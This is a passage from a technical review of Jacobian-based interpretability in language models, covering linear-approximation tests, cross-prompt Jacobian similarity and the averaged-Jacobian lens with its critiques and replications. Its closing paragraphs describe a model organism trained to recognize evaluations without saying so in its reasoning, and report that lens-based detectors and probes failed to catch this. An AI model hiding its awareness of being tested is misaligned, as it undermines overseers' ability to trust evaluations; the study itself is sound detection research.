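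Second, the two peaks describe a modest share of the earlier contribution *a*, which is not concentrated on a few eigenvectors. The 50 largest of its 4,096 components hold a little over 15% of its variance. A calculation with normally distributed entries gives about 10% for a vector pointing in a random direction.

Patrawala and colleagues tested the range of the linear approximation on 46 Jacobians by dividing the error of the linear prediction by the size of the true response. The error was about 5% when α was between −0.1 and 0.1. Reading an eigenvalue of −1 as complete removal applies the Jacobian to the whole contribution, a change ten times as large as at α = −0.1. If the relative error grew in proportion to α, it would be about 50% for complete removal. The nearly linear change in the cosine suggests that the approximation holds up better than that, but a cosine measures only direction,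 so it can't confirm this.

Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". The researchers did not test this idea or identify what the removed directions represent. In the sentiment networks, by contrast, the eigenvectors could be matched to positive and negative words.

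The pattern persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place normalization differently. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that a layer writes too much and the next layer reduces it, which could happen because normalization removes the length of the residual stream from each layer's input. A general reduction also would not strengthen some components while removing others.

### Comparing the sizes of the changes

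These studies measure perturbations in different units, so their results can't go on a single scale.

| Study | Change to the activation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, one site | A vector of chosen absolute length | Error mostly below 20% |
| Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez, prompt pairs | Multiples of the difference between two prompts, with one block left | Predictions close to the measured effect |
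| Patrawala and colleagues, Jacobian error | Up to 10% of the previous layer's contribution | Error of about 5% |
| Patrawala and colleagues, rescaling | Previous contribution removed, doubled or increased further | Nearly linear up to doubling; correction weakens once the contribution more than triples |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Jumps to points in a plane | Partial recovery after middle layers; no linear prediction tested |

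A test perturbation can be much smaller than the distance between residual vectors from different prompts. If residual vectors have length 10 and their mean has length 9.8, as in the earlier example about centring, two typical vectors are about 2.8 apart. If a layer's contribution has length 2, a perturbation of 10% of that contribution has length 0.2, about a fourteenth of that distance. A Jacobian that is accurate to 5% over a distance of 0.2 may therefore be useless for predicting what happens at another prompt. The prompt-pair result is more encouraging, but the two prompts differed by one word and the change passed through only one block.

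### Jacobians at different inputs

If the Jacobians at different inputs agree, one matrix per layer could be used for many prompts. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) tested whether they agree in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, because they wanted to steer a model without computing new Jacobians for every prompt. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed 50 Jacobians of the whole block, including the skip connection, for the final token.

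They compared each pair through its dominant output directions. If U₁ and U₂ hold the top m output directions of two Jacobians, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ hold the corresponding singular values, the score is

similarity = ‖(U₁Σ₁)ᵀ U₂Σ₂‖\* / (‖Σ₁‖ ‖Σ₂‖)

The norm in the numerator is the sum of the singular values, and each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The score is 1 when the matrices have the same dominant output directions with proportional singular values.

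For unrelated prompts, the similarity between Jacobians reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about one concept, such as clouds, it was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. Skifstad and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B. When they mixed code prompts with Japanese or adversarial ones, the Jacobians were more similar within each kind of prompt than between kinds.

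The score does not compare input directions. For example, the output of the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) depends only on the second input coordinate, while the output of the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) depends only on the first. Their similarity is 1 because both have the first coordinate as their output direction, with singular value 1. But the input (0, 1) gives (1, 0) under the first matrix and zero under the second. The coupling score of Aubry and colleagues, which Skifstad and colleagues adapted, also compares input directions.

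The score also doesn't depend on sign, overall size or directions outside the top m. A Jacobian has a similarity of 1 with both its double and its negative, even though its negative pushes the state in exactly the opposite direction. A similarity of 0.8 therefore means that a layer tends to write to the same few directions on different inputs, but the same change could still have different effects on those inputs.

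Skifstad and colleagues also measured the part of the response that the linear approximation misses. For a block F with Jacobian J at a reference state x̄, this remainder is

r(d) = F(x̄ + d) − F(x̄) − Jd

One test estimates a block's curvature by perturbing its input by d and measuring the remainder, which is the part of the output change that the linearization misses. The estimate is twice the remainder's length divided by the squared length of d. For the squaring function, the remainder is d² and the estimate is 2 at every base point. The largest estimate at each layer was used to calculate an upper bound on how far a steered run could stray from its reference path. In ten runs, the actual distance stayed below the bound at every layer.

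This is weaker support for the approximation than it might seem. The curvature estimates come from remainders observed in runs of the same kind, so the bound already reflects the errors it is supposed to limit. A controller also pushed the state toward the reference at every layer, which helps keep d small. When the reference came from a code prompt and the input was Japanese, the remainders grew and the bound became looser, although the steered runs stayed stable.

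A more direct test would use the Jacobian from one prompt to predict the response to a perturbation on another, and report the error as Patrawala and colleagues did for single inputs. The middle layers would be the most informative place to run it because their Jacobians differ most across prompts. These differences are also a problem for any method that averages Jacobians over inputs.

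## Jacobians averaged over many texts

Averaging Jacobians over texts gives one matrix per layer that researchers can apply to any prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic built the Jacobian lens from such averages and used it to turn activations from the middle layers of Claude models into lists of recognizable words. They liken these words to the contents of the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists identify with conscious access. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss how far that comparison holds.

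### How the lens works

Let x_t(l) be the residual stream at token t and layer l, and let L be the last layer. A small change to x_t(l) affects the last layer at token t and at every later token. Each of these effects has its own Jacobian, and the lens uses their mean,

J̄_l = E[ ∂x_t'(L) / ∂x_t(l) ]

where the average E runs over texts, over tokens t, and over all tokens t' from t onward. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, J̄_l has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, however long the prompt is.

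To read an activation x, a researcher multiplies it by J̄_l and treats the result as if it came from the last layer:

lens(x) = softmax( W_U norm(J̄_l x) )

Here W_U is the model's output matrix and norm is its final normalization. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the readout. Each row of W_U J̄_l is a direction in the residual stream for one token, which Gurnee and colleagues call a lens vector. The score for "spider" is high when the activation has a large component along the "spider" lens vector.

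The Jacobian is averaged over many texts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how that prompt uses the word. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) in one text, and rows (1, −3) and (0, 1) in another. Their mean is the identity. The second coordinate affects the first with opposite signs in the two texts, so that effect cancels and the mean keeps only the effect they share.

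Replacing J̄_l with the identity gives the logit lens, an older method that applies the output matrix directly to middle-layer activations. The two lenses give similar results near the end of the model, where J̄_l approaches the identity, and different results in earlier layers.

Gurnee and colleagues compared several recipes on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. They scored each recipe by whether the concept appeared in the readout and how much removing the concept's lens vector changed the output.

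| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Last layer, or the one before it | Stopping one layer early gave slightly better readouts |
| Attention weights | Free to change, or frozen during differentiation | Freezing could increase the effect on the output |
| Type of average | Mean or median | Similar results |
| Number of texts | 1 to 1,000, each 128 tokens long | Ten were enough to beat the logit lens, and more helped modestly |

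They also tried counting only a token's effect on its own output, or only its effect on later tokens. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and reviewed the paper for the commentary collection, points out that the own-output version is only mildly better than the logit lens. Most of the advantage on these tests therefore comes from counting the effect on later tokens. Nanda gives the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan". The model is unlikely to output "basketball" next, but may well output it later.

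### Swapping one concept for another

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the readout includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant". They put the two lens vectors into the columns of a matrix V, found the coefficients c that best describe the activation in terms of those vectors, and exchanged the two coefficients:

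x_new = x + V(swap(c) − c)

The part of x orthogonal to both vectors stays the same. After this change at every token, the model's top answer became "6".

On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" vector might simply contain some of the answer "8", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' vectors. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model represents the animal before it computes the number of legs.

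A further test split a concept direction into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which held 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. The direction was found without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. Over 90 prompts, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the concept's lens coefficients were held at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect passed through lens directions.

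The same lens vector can also work in different questions. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as "France" for "China", in questions about a country's capital, its language and its continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the size of the swap. Most failures involved concepts whose lens vector was only weakly present before the swap, such as number words.

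Some computations do not depend on these directions. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

These tests support the directions in J̄_l, but they are weaker evidence for its magnitudes. J̄_l predicts how far each score moves when the activation changes by a given amount. A swap is a large change, and the tests count how often it changes the answer without comparing the size of the effect to the prediction.

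### The lens and the tuned lens

The tuned lens fits a matrix and a constant vector to each layer to make its readout match the model's final prediction, whereas the Jacobian lens uses an averaged Jacobian. On a prompt that leads through "Mars" to the answer "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onward. The Jacobian lens recovered intermediate concepts better on all six types of prompt that Gurnee and colleagues tried, but was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token.

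A fit can use correlations that are not causal. Suppose the output copies a number from an earlier token, and the current token holds another number whose correlation with the first is 0.9. If both have a variance of 1, the best-fit line from the current token's number to the output has a slope of 0.9. But changing that number does not change the output, so the derivative is 0.

### The uninterpretable early layers

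In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are noisy and mostly meaningless. The lens vectors for different tokens also lie close to a small subspace there, so the lens barely distinguishes them. Readouts become meaningful about 38% of the way through the model, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens misses them. The lens might miss them because J̄_l relates each layer to the end of the model, which is far from the early layers. The researchers also found a change at the same depth without using the lens. They replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other, but from about 38% of the model's depth onward it jumped between them at a threshold. This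 is evidence that the boundary is a real feature of the model, although earlier layers could still hold concepts in a form that the lens misses.

### A shared map without a base point

The Jacobian lens uses one matrix per layer for all texts, so it is the closest transformer counterpart to the linear maps that many reviews shared in the sentiment LSTM. For example, the lens vector for "France" at a given layer is the same in every prompt.

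However, J̄_l averages slopes from many thousands of activations, so it has no base point around which it is accurate. The readout also multiplies J̄_l by the whole activation instead of by a displacement, which leaves out the constant term, as in the Swish example. J̄_l x therefore doesn't estimate the last layer's state, though it indicates which words a direction in the activation tends to promote.

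J̄_l also covers all the remaining layers at once. Dividing one layer's average by the next does not recover the block between them, because the mean of a product generally differs from the product of the means. If two layers multiply a value by 2 and then 3 in one text, and by 4 and then 1 in another, the mean overall factor is 5, but the product of the layers' mean factors, 3 and 2, is 6. The model also never applies J̄_l repeatedly, so the matrix's eigenvalues don't give memory lengths.

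### Is it a best linear approximation?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens as an approximation to the best linear map from an activation to the model's average later output. They start from an identity that holds for any smooth function f of an activation h whose probability density p is smooth, under mild conditions:

E[J_f(h)] = −E[ f(h) s(h)ᵀ ], where s(h) is the gradient of ln p(h)

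If h is Gaussian, s(h) is linear in h and the right side becomes the least-squares matrix W\*, which is Stein's lemma again. Otherwise s(h) has an additional part r(h), and the gap is exactly

W\* − E[J_f(h)] = E[ (f(h) − E f(h)) r(h)ᵀ ]

In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that this gap and the error from the model's curvature both shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. They suggest this explains the noisy early readouts. Their formula for the total error adds the squared gap between two matrices to a squared error in the output, though the two have different units. An exact formula would weight the gap by the covariance of the activations, so their totals are only a rough guide.

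Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, because a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Oskin's comparison of fitted matrices with mean Jacobians supports their objection.

Even if the activations were Gaussian, the average Jacobian could differ from the best linear fit. In the example of the copied number, both numbers could be Gaussian, and the fitted slope would still be 0.9 and the derivative 0. Yan and colleagues treat the later output as a function of one token's activation, but the output also depends on the other tokens, which the Jacobian holds constant. The lens's poor next-token predictions are also evidence against reading it as a best approximation to the output. They may be partly due to other causes, though, since the lens has no constant term and averages over many later tokens.

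Ostrow and colleagues also object that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians in it. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, −3) and (0, 1) both have singular values of about 3.30 and 0.30, but their mean is the identity, whose singular values are both 1. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians from the middle to the end of each of four language models and plotted their singular values in two dimensions. They present these plots as evidence that the mean differs from the individual Jacobians.

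### Growth and consistency

Ostrow and colleagues then derived what the average does preserve. Let K(c, τ) be the Jacobian from a token in context c to the last layer τ tokens later, and let v be a direction of length 1. For each context, G_c is the mean of K(c, τ) over τ, and the lens matrix J̄ is the mean of G_c over contexts. (They start at τ = 1, leaving out the token's effect on its own output.) They define three quantities:

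- magnitude: a(v) = the average length of K(c, τ)v
- consistency across later tokens: ρ_τ(v) = (average length of G_c v) / a(v)
- consistency across contexts: ρ_c(v) = |J̄v| / (average length of G_c v)

Multiplying the three makes the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

|J̄v| = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

The average of a set of vectors is never longer than their average length, so both ratios lie between 0 and 1. The largest singular value of J̄ is the maximum of this product over all directions. The first factor is related to a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, since both measure how much a perturbation grows.

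The table shows three directions whose effects all lie along one output coordinate, in two contexts and at two later tokens.

| Direction | Effects in context 1 | Effects in context 2 | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Weight in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Changes sign between tokens | 10, −6 | 10, −6 | 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Changes sign between contexts | 6, 6 | −4, −4 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

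The third direction has more than twice the average effect of the first but half its weight. This fits the aim of finding concepts that a model uses in the same way across texts, but a direction that matters a lot in one kind of text can disappear from the average.

The formula holds for any collection of matrices, so its value depends on whether the factors predict what the lens finds. Ostrow and colleagues tested this on sequences generated from three hidden variables, each of which is a position on a ring. At each step, a variable moves a set distance with probability λ and otherwise jumps to a random position. Each token reveals all the positions with probability ε and is blank otherwise. For the ideal predictor, a variable's weight in the lens, up to a common factor, is

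λr / |1 − r e^(iθ)|, with r = λ(1 − ε)

where θ is the angle the variable turns per step. This version leaves out an extra random wobble in the variable's motion. With ε = 0.5, a stationary variable has a weight of 0.86 if λ = 0.95 and 0.53 if λ = 0.8. A variable with λ = 0.95 that moves halfway round the ring at every step has a weight of only 0.31, because its effects on successive tokens partly cancel.

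They then trained two-layer transformers on such sequences. When only persistence λ differed, the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every training run. When only speed differed, the ranking was correct in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. In a third experiment, a variable's meaning depended on the previous token. The order again matched the prediction, but the results were noisier, and the transformers treated the least consistent variable much more consistently than the theory predicts.

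Ostrow and colleagues tested these predictions only in toy models. The natural test in a language model would be to compute the three factors for lens vectors that work in a swap and for those that don't.

Because of the magnitude factor, a few large Jacobians can also dominate the average. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of token pairs accounted for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians in Qwen3-8B. When they kept only the largest 20% of pairs, the intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and token, up from 18.7. The gain was uneven, with no improvement on two-step questions.

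### Independent tests

Nanda and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, from 25 texts.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping the concept that the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Asking the model to keep a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Prompts in several languages; prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
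| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated. He suggests that the two-step questions were too easy, because the vectors for pairs such as France and Paris may be linearly related. He also suggests that the failures could come from his team's mistakes or from a weaker model. The two-step result still matters, because in Claude the order of the two swaps was the main evidence that the model used the intermediate concept. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but to produce many false positives.

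A replication on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium failed. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Next-token prediction is a poor test of the Jacobian lens, which did badly on it in Claude too. But the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where it should have had an advantage. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text improved its typical rank in early layers about twentyfold, which suggests that unusual Jacobians at the start of a text distort the average. It still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

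*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) used a model's averaged Jacobian to turn words for doubt and certainty into directions in the model's residual stream, then subtracted one set from the other. Combined with the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, these directions gave a confidence score that beat established methods across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. Shifting activations along these directions could make a model hesitate even on simple questions. The score includes a standard uncertainty measure, so the benchmark results don't isolate the Jacobians' contribution, but the interventions test the directions themselves.

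The lens did poorly at detecting whether a model had recognized a test without saying so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it recognized an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They built the lens from the original model and tested 22 variations of a score that summed the probabilities the lens gave to words about evaluation and deployment. None reliably predicted whether the sign would appear, and neither did ten linear probes or a model trained to answer questions about activations.

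The label may be part of the problem, because the sign may track exam-style questions more than the general idea of being evaluated, which the lens readouts were meant to detect. Without a system prompt, the trained model added the sign to 91% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It added the sign to none of its answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, although the original model had mentioned being tested in its responses to 14% of those prompts.
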